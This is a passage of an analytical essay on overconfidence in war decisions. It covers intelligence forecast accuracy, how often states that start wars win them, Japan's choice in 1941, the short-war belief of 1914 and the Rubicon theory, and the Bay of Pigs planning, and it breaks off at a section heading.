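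Miller tested other explanations and concludes that the agencies learned from these failures. President Kennedy gave nuclear proliferation a higher priority, but he took office in 1961, after the improvement had begun. New spy satellites mostly watched other countries' nuclear programmes, and the later estimates were no vaguer than the early ones. Accuracy also rose much more for the countries the agencies had singled out as targets in 1958, which fits the idea that they were correcting particular errors. But many of the assessments concern the same few countries, so the agencies may have corrected a handful of mistaken beliefs without getting better at judging uncertainty in general.

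More recent American reports also erred towards false positives, although each reflected a consensus of experts from several agencies. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, examined 99 forecasts from 41 such reports. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five other analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. Of 24 events the reports seemed to rate about 70% likely, only 8 happened. Stastny and Lehner suspect their questions were unusually hard.

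The five readers may have caused the problem. They gave their own forecasts before interpreting each report, and *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) found that their forecasts and interpretations were strongly correlated. Mandel argues that the study largely measured what the readers believed. Their interpretations of the same report sometimes differed by 50 points or more, so these results are much weaker evidence about official analysis than the Canadian ones, for which the analysts supplied their own numbers.

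The Canadians probably also did well because they were writing about regions they knew well, while Friedman's officials had to answer questions on anything from oil exports to the death toll in Nigeria. Careful procedure may help people find the right answer more than it helps them judge how sure to be. Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, examined 105 assessments by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces. More rigorous work was associated with more successful predictions, but only weakly related to the precision of the probabilities.

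No one has yet given the same officials the same questions both as a quick survey and as reviewed analysis, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from review and how much from expertise or the choice of questions. Heads of government may receive cautious analysis from a good agency and still decide by instinct. Friedman notes that the most senior officials rarely use the structured methods they expect of their analysts.

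### Certainty and the strength of one's own side

The survey had no questions about how strong the officials' own forces were or whether their country would win a war. An official may be too certain of defeat, and will then argue for peace more firmly than the facts justify.

Even so, excessive certainty could produce overconfident attacks without any bias towards one's own side. Suppose leaders judged their chances in war as accurately as the officials judged the statements in the survey, and attacked only if they thought they had a 90% chance of winning. They would win 57% of their wars. Leaders who put their chances at 10% would stay at peace, although they would have won about a third of the time if they had attacked. That would also be a serious mistake, but it would leave no lost wars for historians to study.

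## How states that attacked first have fared, and Japan's choice in 1941

Political scientists have counted how often states that start wars win them. An attacker can usually choose its enemy and when to attack. If leaders judged their chances well and started wars only when the odds were good, they should win clearly more than half of them.

### Counting the winners

Older counts fit that expectation. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who argues that states go to war after careful calculation, found that initiators won 42 of 58 wars between states from 1815 to 1974, or 72%. Wang and Ray (1994) studied more than a hundred great-power wars since 1495 and found that initiators won 52% to 56% of them in each of the first three centuries, 74% in the nineteenth and 67% in the twentieth.

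Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?*, a working paper from about 2005, report both of these counts but reach a less flattering result themselves. They examined 79 wars from 1815 to 1991, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Two databases sometimes disagree about who won, so they averaged the two. Initiators won 55% of the wars and lost 30%, and the rest were undecided. Their success fell sharply over time. (The last column is calculated from their figures, and the last row is part of the row above it.)

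| Period | Wars | Won | Lost | Undecided | Won, leaving out undecided wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% | 78% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% | 53% |
| 1946–1991 | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% | 45% |

States kept starting wars at a steady rate after 1920, even as their chances of winning fell. Lindley and Schildkraut conclude that misjudgment has come to dominate decisions for war, and that governments are not learning from each other's failures.

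The size of the decline depends on definitions. A third of initiators won after 1945, or nearly half if we count only wars with a clear result. It is also hard to say who started a war. In one database, the initiator is the state that made the first military move of any kind, which makes Poland the initiator of the Second World War. Lindley and Schildkraut mainly choose the state that wanted to overturn the existing order. If we instead choose the state that first attacked in strength, and use the database with the looser criteria for naming a winner, the success rate falls less, from 75% up to 1900 to 53% afterwards. Every version Lindley and Schildkraut tried shows a decline. But 23 wars is a small sample, and attackers with an even chance of winning each war would win eight or fewer of them about one time in ten.

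Attackers did especially badly when other countries joined in. Attackers at least three times as strong as their targets won 72% of the wars that stayed between the original opponents, but only two of the eight that outsiders joined. Outsiders helped the target in five of those eight, and the attacker won none of those five. Strong states may therefore misjudge who will help their enemy more than they misjudge their own armies. But outsiders helped the target in only 9 of the 79 wars, so attackers may usually be right that nobody will intervene. A war that goes badly also lasts longer, which gives outsiders more time to join.

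The newest count, in Lebow's *Why Nations Still Fight* (2025), finds 88 significant uses of force between states since 1945, nearly three-quarters of which involved miscalculation. Lebow includes military interventions as well as wars because he sees no sound way to separate them. His earlier study of wars involving great and rising powers since 1648 found that initiators won about half of them militarily and achieved their political goals in about a quarter.

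### Good bets that fail and bad ones that succeed

Lindley and Schildkraut assume that states start wars intending to win, so they treat every victory as a sound decision and every defeat as a miscalculation, but neither inference is reliable.

Leaders who won three in four of the wars they started would still have been overconfident if they had all been certain of victory. Counting victories also misses cases where a leader correctly predicts who will win but badly underestimates how long the war will last or how many soldiers will die. When the Soviet Union attacked Finland in November 1939, it expected to win within weeks. It won, but the war took more than three months and killed over 100,000 Soviet soldiers.

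A low success rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose a state wants something worth 100 that its rival refuses to share, and a war would do it damage equal to 10. With a one-in-three chance of winning, the war is worth 23 to it on average (33 minus 10), so fighting is better than getting nothing. Leaders who judged their chances accurately and fought many such wars would lose two-thirds of them. Some leaders may not even need to win. Many historians think the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat attacked Israel in 1973 knowing that he could not defeat it, hoping the war would create enough international pressure to recover the land Egypt had lost in 1967. Lindley and Schildkraut reply that Sadat would have preferred a real victory, which is no doubt true but does not show that he misjudged his chances of one.

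A country's political system may affect how risky a war its leaders are willing to start. Reiter and Stam (1998), in *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory*, found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to win the wars they started between 1816 and 1982. Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, attribute this to voters, who may remove a leader for losing. Autocrats usually keep power even after a defeat, so they will sometimes start a war they know they will probably lose if the prize is tempting enough. If this explanation is right, autocrats' defeats are partly a result of how little they personally had to lose, which makes those defeats weaker evidence about their judgment.

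Lebow's findings fit this picture poorly. He observes that democracies have started more wars and interventions than other states, that the United States has started the most, followed by Russia, and that most uses of force fail. However, he covers many smaller operations and gives more weight to political results than to military ones. He also concludes from his case studies that leaders often had the information they needed and ignored it, and that many never seriously compared the likely losses and gains. This is better evidence of misjudgment than a defeat alone, though Lebow knew how each war had ended when he assessed the decision to start it.

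Lindley and Schildkraut rightly argue that there is no reason for attackers' luck to worsen over time, so a falling success rate means that leaders either misjudge their chances more often or accept worse odds. They favour the first explanation, because they know of nobody who argues that attackers now generally prefer losing. But a leader can accept bad odds without wanting to lose, if he believes that peace would be worse.

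### Japan attacks with its doubts in the open

By the summer of 1941, Japan had been fighting in China for four years. In July it moved troops into southern French Indochina, and the United States froze Japanese assets in response. Moriyama explains in *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941* that Washington still issued licences to export oil but gave Japan no way to pay for it, so the freeze became an embargo. Kingston writes in *A High-Stakes Gamble*, a review of Eri Hotta's history of the decision for war, that Japan had bought 90% of its petroleum from the United States. Japan's reserves would last about two years in peacetime and eighteen months in war.

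Overconfidence helped create this crisis. Earlier in the year, the army and navy had concluded, partly from decoded messages, that they could avoid a decisive confrontation if they left British and Dutch territory alone. The American reaction surprised them.

Japan's leaders largely understood what a war would involve. In late August 1941 the Total War Research Institute, a body set up by the cabinet, concluded that Japan would lose any war with the United States. The War Ministry and army intelligence had made similar estimates, according to Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026). Shigeru Ishiba recalled in *Reflection by Prime Minister* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, October 2025) that the Akimaru Agency, a research group in the Army Ministry, had also predicted defeat. Kingston reports that the Japanese government put American industrial output at 74 times Japan's. Hata's *Comparative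 Analysis of Japan and U.S. Global Strategy 1941-43* puts the ratio at ten to one for national power, a broader measure.

The navy would have to do most of the fighting against the Americans, and its leaders did not promise victory in a long war. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet, expected to "run wild" for six months or a year, but said, "I have utterly no confidence for the second and third years" (quoted by HistoryNet). The chief of the naval staff, Osami Nagano, reportedly compared war to an operation on a gravely ill patient. He said the government had concluded that Japan would perish if it did not fight and might perish if it did, but that a nation that perished without fighting would also lose its soul.

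Nagano's argument could hold even if Japan's leaders expected to lose. Suppose they valued keeping their empire at 100, defeat at 0 and giving in to American demands at 15. They would then prefer war if they thought their chance of winning was above 15%. If they had valued giving in at 50, they would have needed better than even odds. The decision therefore depended at least as much on how bad they thought giving in would be as on how likely they thought they were to win.

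Japan's leaders probably made their worst mistake in judging how bad peace would be. The United States wanted Japanese troops out of China. Withdrawing would have been humiliating, but Japan would have survived. The war killed about three million Japanese, and Japan lost its whole empire, including its territory in China. Mitsumasa Yonai, an admiral and former prime minister, had warned that in trying to escape a gradual decline Japan might bring on sudden ruin. Kahneman and Renshon's hawkish biases include a willingness to gamble when the alternative is a certain loss, and this describes Nagano's reasoning better than positive illusions do. Some German leaders had reasoned similarly in 1914.

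Scholars still disagree about how rational the decision was. Lindley and Schildkraut cite Saburo Ienaga, who thought extreme nationalism had taken hold of Japan, and Scott Sagan, who argues that its leaders weighed their options and chose war rationally. Japan's plan for ending the war, which the government and military leaders approved on 15 November, gives some support to both views. As Hata describes it, Japan would seize the oil and other resources of South-East Asia and hold on. Germany would defeat the Soviet Union and force Britain to give in, and the Americans would then lose the will to fight. Japan could hope for a draw at most, since it could not reach the United States to defeat it.

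This aim was modest, but the plan relied on several hopeful assumptions. If Germany had an even chance of beating the Soviet Union, then an even chance of beating Britain, and the Americans then had an even chance of giving up, the plan would work one time in eight. Hata found few traces of discussion of the plan before its approval. In the week of Pearl Harbor, the Soviet army began driving the Germans back from Moscow, so Japan might have learned a good deal by waiting a little longer, though waiting would have used up more of its oil.

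Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, finds that the Japanese were still overconfident. They underestimated how united and determined Americans would be once attacked, and overestimated how far their own fighting spirit could make up for American wealth. Record also finds that leaders in Washington were wrong to expect sanctions to deter Japan, and that they underrated the role of fear and honour in its decisions.

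Japan's leaders became more confident once they started winning. In early 1942, after victories that exceeded their expectations, officers drew up plans to occupy Australia, Hawaii and India. A research department in the Army Ministry proposed a Japanese government for Alaska that would also rule western Canada and the state of Washington. The high command never adopted this proposal, and the navy's plans for Hawaii ended with its defeat at Midway that June.

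Moriyama blames the government's decision-making system for leading so many doubters to agree to the war. A single dissenting minister could block the cabinet and force it to resign, so officials wrote policies vague enough, and sometimes contradictory enough, for everyone to accept. The September decision to prepare for war while negotiating was one of these compromises, and the military treated it as permission to go ahead if the Americans did not give way. In Hotta's account, as Kingston summarises it, leaders expressed grave doubts in private, but pride and loyalty to their own institutions kept them from doing so in public, and each waited for somebody else to stop the war. Japan already had accurate forecasts, so better ones would not have helped much.

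We should treat some of the doubts with caution, since leaders who took their country into a disastrous war have reason to say afterward that they foresaw the result. Late in life Koichi Kido, the emperor's close adviser, said he had chosen a hopeless war so that Japan could start again from the beginning. The institute's study and Yamamoto's warning are better evidence, because both came before the attack.

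### The Gulf War of 1991

Governments can also be too pessimistic. Before an American-led coalition attacked the Iraqi forces occupying Kuwait in January 1991, American military planners expected thousands of casualties. About 150 Americans died in battle. The planners' figures may not have been their best guesses, because they had good reason to prepare for a bad outcome: having too few hospital beds is worse than having too many. They could also have been confident of winning even though they overestimated casualties.

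A count of initiators' wins and losses would miss this error. Iraq started the conflict by seizing Kuwait in 1990, so the war would normally count as an Iraqi failure, and Lebow cites the seizure as an example of serious miscalculation. If the American forecasts had frightened Washington into leaving Kuwait to Iraq, there would have been no campaign to prove them wrong. Lebow accepts that exaggerated fears of an enemy can prevent wars, but he studies only cases in which somebody used force.

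### How common is the error?

The attackers of 1946 to 1991 were probably overconfident on average. To be well calibrated as a group, they must on average have given themselves about a one-in-three chance of winning, or a little under one in two if we leave out the undecided wars. Japan's leaders may have been that pessimistic in 1941, but it is hard to believe that most attackers were. This conclusion is narrower than one about the effect of misperception on war, where Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, thought it impossible "to draw any definitive conclusions" because there are so many kinds of misperception and of war.

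The same reasoning shows no such error before 1900. Attackers won nearly three-quarters of their wars in that period, so they were overconfident about winning only if they put their chances even higher. They may still have underestimated their losses. The record since 1900 doesn't show how leaders in general judged their chances, because those who doubted them more often stayed at peace.

None of these counts measures how often leaders overrate their own side. Lebow's figure of nearly three-quarters comes closest, but it also includes attackers who misjudged the enemy's intentions or failed to plan beyond the first stage of a war. The share of attackers who overrated their own strength is probably lower.

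## Europe in 1914 and the belief in a short war

The First World War is the usual example of leaders who expected an easy victory, and one of the two wars in which Johnson found strong positive illusions. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. A month later Austria-Hungary, with a promise of German support, declared war on Serbia. Russia mobilised to protect Serbia, Germany declared war on Russia and its ally France, and Britain entered the war on 4 August after German troops crossed into Belgium. *Dreams and Nightmares* (1999) recounts that the generals of the continental powers opened with huge offensives, all of which had failed by mid-September. The war went on for another four years.

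### The classic account

In 1958 the historian Bernadotte Schmitt wrote that many people in 1914 had expected a brief war. Few took the British field marshal Lord Kitchener seriously when he said it would last at least three years. *The short-war illusion* (Farrar, 1972), a study of German strategy in the first months of fighting, popularised the name for this belief. *Imagined War* (Morgan-Owen, 2025) traces how the claim that people had expected a short war became the accepted view in the 1970s and 1980s. The claim was appealing because it seemed that governments would have tried harder to avoid the war if they had foreseen four years of slaughter.

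*The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (Van Evera, 1984) argued that Europe's soldiers and politicians believed attackers had the advantage, while machine guns, barbed wire and railways were giving it to defenders. They largely ignored the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, which had shown the strength of entrenched defenders. The French deputy Émile Driant said in 1912 that the first great battle would decide the whole war, and the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, spoke of a "brief storm".

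Some of the reasoning was bad. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allies' supreme commander, claimed to prove mathematically that better guns help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and each man fires once a minute, he argued, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If each man can fire ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. But the ratio is still two to one, and men crossing open ground are much easier to hit than men in a trench. If one in twenty of the defenders' bullets hits, the attackers lose 50 men in the first minute at the slower rate of fire and 500 at the faster one.

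Germany's war plan also seems to support the classic account. In December 1905 Alfred von Schlieffen, then head of the General Staff, proposed to march through Belgium and the Netherlands, bypass the French fortresses and destroy the French army about forty days after mobilising. The troops would then turn east against Russia. Nobody worked out the eastern half of the plan, as Oliver Stein notes in 1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*.

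Van Evera thought the cult of the offensive helped cause the war because it made waiting look dangerous. If attacking is easy, a small advantage in numbers lets a state conquer much more territory. It then gains more by mobilising first and loses more by waiting while a rival grows stronger. Van Evera presents the belief that attackers have the advantage and the belief that the war will be short as parts of one outlook, but this argument requires only the first.

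### What the planners expected

Schlieffen was sure that Germany could beat France within weeks, but his successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, was not. In a 1905 letter to his wife, quoted in Macmillan's *Looking Back Looking Ahead*, Moltke predicted a "long, weary struggle" that no single battle would end. As chief of staff he tried to build up supplies for such a war, but the Prussian War Ministry stopped him. According to Stein, officials there assumed that modern economies were so sensitive that whichever side lost the early battles would give up.

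Moltke also took the Netherlands out of the invasion route. He wanted to keep it neutral as a "wind pipe" through which Germany could keep importing supplies if Britain blockaded its coast. His armies now had to pass through a narrower stretch of Belgium and seize the fortress of Liège at the very start, which left less time for diplomacy. Because Moltke accepted these drawbacks, the change is better evidence of his views than a gloomy letter. However, it shows only that he took the possibility of a long war seriously, not that he expected one.

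The historian Stig Förster went further, treating the German General Staff's belief in a short war as a myth in *Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges, 1871-1914* (1995). In an essay in *Lange und kurze Wege in den Ersten Weltkrieg* (Burkhardt, Becker, Förster and Kronenbitter, 1996), he argued that Moltke and his colleagues knew the war would be long, and that Germany therefore very probably could not win it. Allan Mitchell, reviewing the volume, objected that Förster could not explain why Moltke then kept Schlieffen's plan, with changes, and repeatedly urged a preventive war. Förster himself wrote that a firm judgment would have to wait for more research.

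Part of the answer may be that a pessimist would also have wanted such a plan. A general who thinks his country would lose a long war has good reason to stake everything on a short one, even if the chance of success is small. The Conversation's *Was Europe really ready for World War I?* calls the short war "a hope, not a calculation", and Morgan-Owen describes Germany's search for a quick victory as a response to the fear of a long war. So we can't infer from the plan alone what the planners expected.

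*The New History of World War I and What It Means* argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe and knew it would almost certainly be long and bloody. According to Mombauer, in *Guilt or Responsibility?* (2015), few historians accept that Germany planned the war in advance to achieve aggressive aims, though by the 1990s most thought it bore more responsibility than the other great powers. German leaders could still have expected a long and bloody war even if they weren't seeking to dominate Europe.

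General Joseph Joffre declared in 1912 that the French army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive", and Van Evera quotes him as a believer in the cult of the offensive. Morgan-Owen thinks Joffre's aims in August 1914 were more modest. His attacks were meant to pin down German troops while Russia invaded East Prussia, and the combined effect was supposed to persuade Germany to negotiate. Joffre refused to explain his strategy, partly to protect his own authority, so historians have to infer much of what he intended. Even Foch, who believed strongly in attack, wrote that national wars would absorb all of a nation's resources.

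Russian planners had once intended to retreat and use the time to finish mobilising. After 1911 they shifted towards attacking, partly because Russian Poland was hard to defend and partly to save France from a rapid defeat. They hoped for a quick success against Austria-Hungary, but they tended to think that both Russia and Germany could sustain a long war.

Britain had the most reason to want a long war, because its small professional army could do little in a short one. Troops from India and the Dominions would take months to arrive. Kitchener began to raise a mass army that could not be ready until well into 1915, and this caused remarkably little political argument. The government insured shipping against war risks and bought sugar to prevent shortages, while the Admiralty requisitioned millions of tons of merchant ships. In mid-August Winston Churchill, the minister for the navy, ordered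 destroyers and submarines that could not enter service before the middle of 1915. Most of these measures came after Britain had declared war, so they are only indirect evidence of what ministers expected when they decided to fight. But it would be odd if ministers had changed their minds so much within days.

Morgan-Owen concludes that no side's military or political leaders had reached a consensus that the war would be short. He thinks most of the evidence suggests that leaders expected a major war to be costly and could not say how long it would last. His conclusion is compatible with many individuals having expected a short war. Stein finds that this belief was widespread in Schlieffen's circle and in the War Ministry, where one consequence was that Moltke did not get the stockpiles he wanted.

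Much of the revisionist work also concerns soldiers, but civilians decided on war in Germany, France and Britain. Bethmann Hollweg was a civilian, so his "brief storm" remark deserves more weight than a general's boast about the offensive. Morgan-Owen replies that many leading politicians were in despair during the crisis, which is hard to reconcile with a widespread expectation of swift victory.

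### What they overrated

A leader can foresee a long war and still be too confident of winning it. He can also overrate one part of his position while judging the rest realistically.

The General Staff's planning for the invasion of France shows something close to overprecision. Schlieffen's planners set where the troops should be on each day of the advance. From about 1910 German intelligence knew that Russia could mobilise faster than Schlieffen had assumed, which left less time to defeat France. Yet in 1913 Moltke cancelled the alternative plan to deploy mainly in the east, so Germany could no longer fight Russia without attacking France first. Stein finds that the planners underestimated their opponents and made too little allowance for the unpredictability of war. They could make these errors even while doubting that the plan would bring victory.

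The German navy's planning was worse. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz had built a battle fleet that he thought was large enough to make Britain accept German ambitions, because even a victorious Royal Navy would lose too many ships to keep command of the sea. Instead, the British became more hostile. Tirpitz prepared for a decisive battle near Heligoland, an island off the German coast, because he expected the Royal Navy to blockade Germany from close to shore. In 1912 the British began to plan a distant blockade, which made such a battle unlikely. In 1913 the German naval staff ran a war game to test an attack on the British fleet in British waters. The game ended with the German fleet destroyed, but the navy never produced another plan.

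Germany's opponents overestimated one another. British observers, impressed by Russia's military reforms, expected the Russian "steam-roller" to deal the decisive blow in the east while the western armies held the Germans in place. Some in France and Russia thought British sea power would end the war within four months by cutting Germany off from overseas trade. Each country could therefore be fairly modest about its own forces and still be too hopeful about the war. Asking leaders only about the strength of their own army would not reveal this error.

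German leaders also overrated their power to frighten others. In February 1914 the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, predicted that Britain would stay neutral in a European war, adding, "We have not built our fleet in vain". Van Evera attributes such hopes to a common German belief that weaker states tend to join a powerful one rather than combine against it.

During much of July, the government in Berlin also hoped that the war would stay between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Mombauer reports that the governments in Paris and St Petersburg saw a chance of a diplomatic victory and were willing to risk war to get it. Each side's hopes depended on the other giving way. This resembles the mutual optimism that Blainey described, except that each side was optimistic that its opponent would back down, rather than that it would win a war. This optimism may have mattered more in July 1914 than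 estimates of how long the fighting would last, because a government that expects its rival to back down has less reason to ask whether it could win.

### Why fight without confidence?

Fear of decline is the best-documented motive in Germany. The General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest, Russia would be too strong for Germany to defeat. In December 1912, Moltke said he wanted war "the sooner, the better". Jagow's notes, reproduced by the Landeszentrale für politische Bildung Thüringen, a German civic-education agency, record that Moltke told him a few months before the war that Germany should fight a preventive war while it was still more or less a match for its enemies. DW's *Helmuth von Moltke* (2014) describes both his eagerness for war and his admission that nobody knew how it would all end.

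Like Japan's leaders in 1941, a German who reasoned this way could choose a war he expected to lose. Suppose victory is worth 100 to Germany, defeat 0 and continued peace 60, and its chance of winning is 40% now but will be 20% in 1917. Fighting now is worth 40, less than peace. But if war is certain to come by 1917, waiting is worth only 20, so Germany should attack at once. If the chance of a later war is only 25%, waiting is worth 50 and attacking is a mistake. With these numbers, attacking is better only if the chance of a later war is above 50%.

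Moltke and his colleagues thought a later war was inevitable, and this belief may have been a worse mistake than any they made about their army. Europe had come through a series of war scares without a general war. The historian Holger Afflerbach sees as much evidence that these scares led people to expect a negotiated way out as evidence that they made war seem certain. Several other historians have stressed how much relations between the powers improved at times before 1914.

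Förster argues that Germany's army leaders accepted the risk of war partly to protect "their elevated position in German society", which depended on their claim to be able to win wars. The army owed its prestige to the victories that had unified Germany in 1871, and a general who told the chancellor that Germany could no longer win would have undermined that claim. This may explain why doubts within the General Staff did so little to restrain the government, though the motive is hard to prove because officers had strong reasons to hide it.

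Honour also influenced leaders in Austria-Hungary and Russia, who feared that inaction would make them look weak. Some senior Russian soldiers saw little choice but to fight, however costly and uncertain the war might be. Austria-Hungary was so determined to punish Serbia that it accepted a probable war with Russia. Kronenbitter, in his essay on Vienna in the same volume as Förster's, finds that Austria-Hungary's military planners, like Germany's, focused on winning an early local advantage and neglected to prepare for the long European war that they had every reason to expect.

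The countries that joined later provide a rough test of whether leaders needed to believe in a short war. The Ottoman Empire, Italy, Bulgaria and Romania all entered after the first battles, so their leaders must have known how destructive the fighting was. In February 1915 an official Italian inquiry found an "overwhelming lack of enthusiasm" for war among the public, but Italy still joined that May. Morgan-Owen concludes that these governments thought necessity and opportunity outweighed the difficulties. Their leaders may still have hoped that their armies would tip the balance and end the war soon.

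### The Rubicon theory

Johnson returned to the subject with the political scientist Dominic Tierney in *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011), which tries to explain why states that fear one another in peacetime become overconfident on the eve of war. The name refers to the river Julius Caesar crossed in 49 BC, committing himself to civil war.

The theory comes from experimental psychology. People who have not yet decided tend to be in a "deliberative" mind-set and weigh costs, benefits and risks fairly impartially. Once they have decided, they tend to switch to an "implemental" mind-set and concentrate on carrying out the decision. They become less open to unwelcome information, judge themselves more favourably, exaggerate their control over events and grow more optimistic. Johnson and Tierney argue that leaders make the same switch when they come to see war as imminent, and that this makes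 them less willing to bargain and more attracted to overambitious war plans.

This could reconcile Moltke's years of worry with the classic account. He and others may have been afraid until July 1914 and overconfident afterwards. If so, the same people should sound more hopeful as war approached. Few statements survive, but some are dated.

| When | Who | What he said or did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
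| February 1914 | Jagow | Predicted British neutrality | Van Evera |
| A few months before the war | Moltke | Thought Germany could still more or less hold its own | Landeszentrale für politische Bildung Thüringen |
| 29 July 1914 | Moltke | Predicted the ruin of almost all European civilisation for decades | Moltke |
| Eve of Britain's entry | Edward Grey, British foreign secretary | Said the lamps were going out all over Europe | The Conversation |
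| 3 August 1914 | Moltke | Counted on a possible understanding with Belgium | Van Evera |
| Mid-August 1914 | Churchill | Ordered warships for a war of more than six months | Morgan-Owen |

Moltke is the most useful case because we have his words from before and during the crisis. In his memorandum of 29 July to Bethmann Hollweg, published as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, he described how each country's mobilisation would force the next to mobilise. He thought only a "last-minute miracle" could now prevent war, so by Johnson and Tierney's account he should already have become more confident. Yet he predicted "the mutual destruction of the civilized states of Europe" and warned that Germany's military position was worsening daily.

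Moltke wanted the government to act quickly, which gave him reason to stress the danger of delay, so the memorandum is not a neutral record of his mood. He also predicted disaster for Europe as a whole without saying that Germany would lose, so he may still have expected to win.

Moltke's hope about Belgium fits the theory better. By 3 August Germany was at war with Russia, and he thought the Belgians might come to terms once they understood how serious their situation was. They fought instead. But this is one remark about a small country, and Jagow had been just as optimistic about Britain six months earlier. Most of the errors described above also came before the crisis, so a change of mind-set in July 1914 cannot explain them. Tirpitz had been building his fleet since 1898, and Schlieffen set out his forty-day timetable in 1905.

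The evidence from London does not show a surge of confidence either. Grey was gloomy as Britain went to war. After the war had begun, Churchill wrote that the whole shipbuilding position "must be reviewed after the first six months of war", and the Admiralty told ministers to expect losses. British leaders were plainly preparing for a long fight, though they may have been too sure of winning in the end.

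The theory fits the public somewhat better. Germans volunteered in large numbers after the war began, and Britain's rush to enlist started almost a month after its declaration of war. Morgan-Owen explains that talk of the war "being over by Christmas" spread in this period as a reproach to men who had not yet joined up. He also suggests that some people came to expect the war to be short as a way of coping with it. In these cases, optimism seems to have followed commitment. But these people had not chosen the war, and social pressure to appear patriotic could explain much of what they said.

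Timing is also a problem, because confidence that appears only after a leader has decided to fight cannot have caused the decision. Johnson and Tierney can answer that leaders may regard war as settled while peace is still possible, and that their new confidence then makes them reject it. To show this for 1914, historians would need evidence that a government turned down a workable compromise because it had become surer of victory. Moltke's memorandum suggests a different reason for haste: he wanted to know as soon as possible whether Russia and France would fight because he feared their preparations would hurt Germany's chances.

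The Rubicon theory therefore does little to support the claim that overconfidence about victory caused the war. The better evidence of overconfidence in 1914 concerns expectations about how other countries would behave. The theory may do more to explain why the war lasted so long. British and French commanders kept expecting a breakthrough until 1917. German leaders had many reasons by then to doubt that force could save them, but they trusted first in unrestricted submarine warfare and then in the offensives of spring 1918.

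## The Bay of Pigs in 1961 and groupthink

In April 1961 the United States landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, on Cuba's south coast, to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them in three days. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Bay of Pigs Invasion*, historians of American foreign relations rank it the thirteenth worst US foreign policy decision.

President John F. Kennedy had been in office for less than three months when the Bay of Pigs invasion began, but he had very able advisers. After it failed, he asked, "How could we have been so stupid?" The psychologist Irving Janis addressed that question in *Groupthink*, and his answer became the best-known theory of how a leader's advisers can fail to stop a bad plan.

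### A plan that kept changing

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began the project in 1960, under President Eisenhower. It first planned to slip guerrillas into Cuba and supply a growing resistance. According to the teaching case *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, Castro's grip on the island had made that look hopeless by November, and Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, decided to rely mainly on a landing force. But in notes for a briefing that month, some CIA staff judged that even 1,500 to 3,000 men could not secure a beach and an airstrip unless the Defense Department took part.

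The plan that reached Kennedy early in 1961 would land about 1,000 Cuban exiles near the town of Trinidad, and CIA officials told him it was sound. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, which condenses the official documents, shows that Kennedy wanted Castro gone but disliked how openly the plan involved the United States. On 11 March he asked for something less conspicuous. Four days later the CIA proposed the Bay of Pigs, a thinly populated swamp about 100 miles west of Trinidad. It had an airstrip that could take bombers, so air raids would seem to come from inside Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, called the new plan feasible but thought the Trinidad plan was more likely to succeed.

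Three beliefs made the invasion attractive, and the move to the Bay of Pigs weakened two of them.

The plan relied partly on Cubans rising against Castro. The exiles had 826 ground troops, while Castro had an army of 32,000, including police, and a militia of at least 200,000. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote on 3 February that the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead unless the invaders got help from a popular uprising or substantial reinforcement (State Department, *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*). The CIA was counting on volunteers, and the first ships would carry arms for 1,500 of them, but the chiefs said nobody could estimate how many would come. Volunteers were even less likely to appear around the Bay of Pigs, a swampy area where few people lived. When CIA officials later played down the idea of an immediate uprising, Robert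 Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, asked why someone had acquired arms for 30,000 men.

Another belief was that Washington could hide its part in the invasion. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, never accepted this. In February he warned in *Memorandum From the Presidentʼs Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy* that the world would blame the United States however well it disguised the action. By April Kennedy himself recognised that people would accuse his government, but he still gave up military strength to make a denial sound plausible. Lemnitzer (1961), in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Lemnitzer)*, accordingly told American destroyers to stay at least 20 miles from the landing area.

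The last belief was that a defeated force could escape to the mountains and fight on as guerrillas. In a February memo reproduced by the A-Mark Foundation, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy told Kennedy that the CIA and the Defense Department saw this as the worst likely outcome. Such an escape was plausible from Trinidad, which lies beside the Escambray mountains, but from the Bay of Pigs the men would have had to cross a lot of swamp and hostile country to reach them.

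On 29 March Kennedy asked whether the men could disappear into the countryside if the landing failed, and Bissell replied that the whole force would have to withdraw. Yet the official inquiry, led by General Maxwell Taylor, found that Kennedy and his top officials had approved the invasion largely because they thought the men could turn to guerrilla warfare if they lost the beachhead. The surviving summaries don't explain why they still believed this after Bissell's answer. The exiles' training would not have corrected the belief, because their officers had discussed how a beaten force could turn to guerrilla warfare but, for security reasons, had not discussed the area where they would land.

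### "A fair chance"

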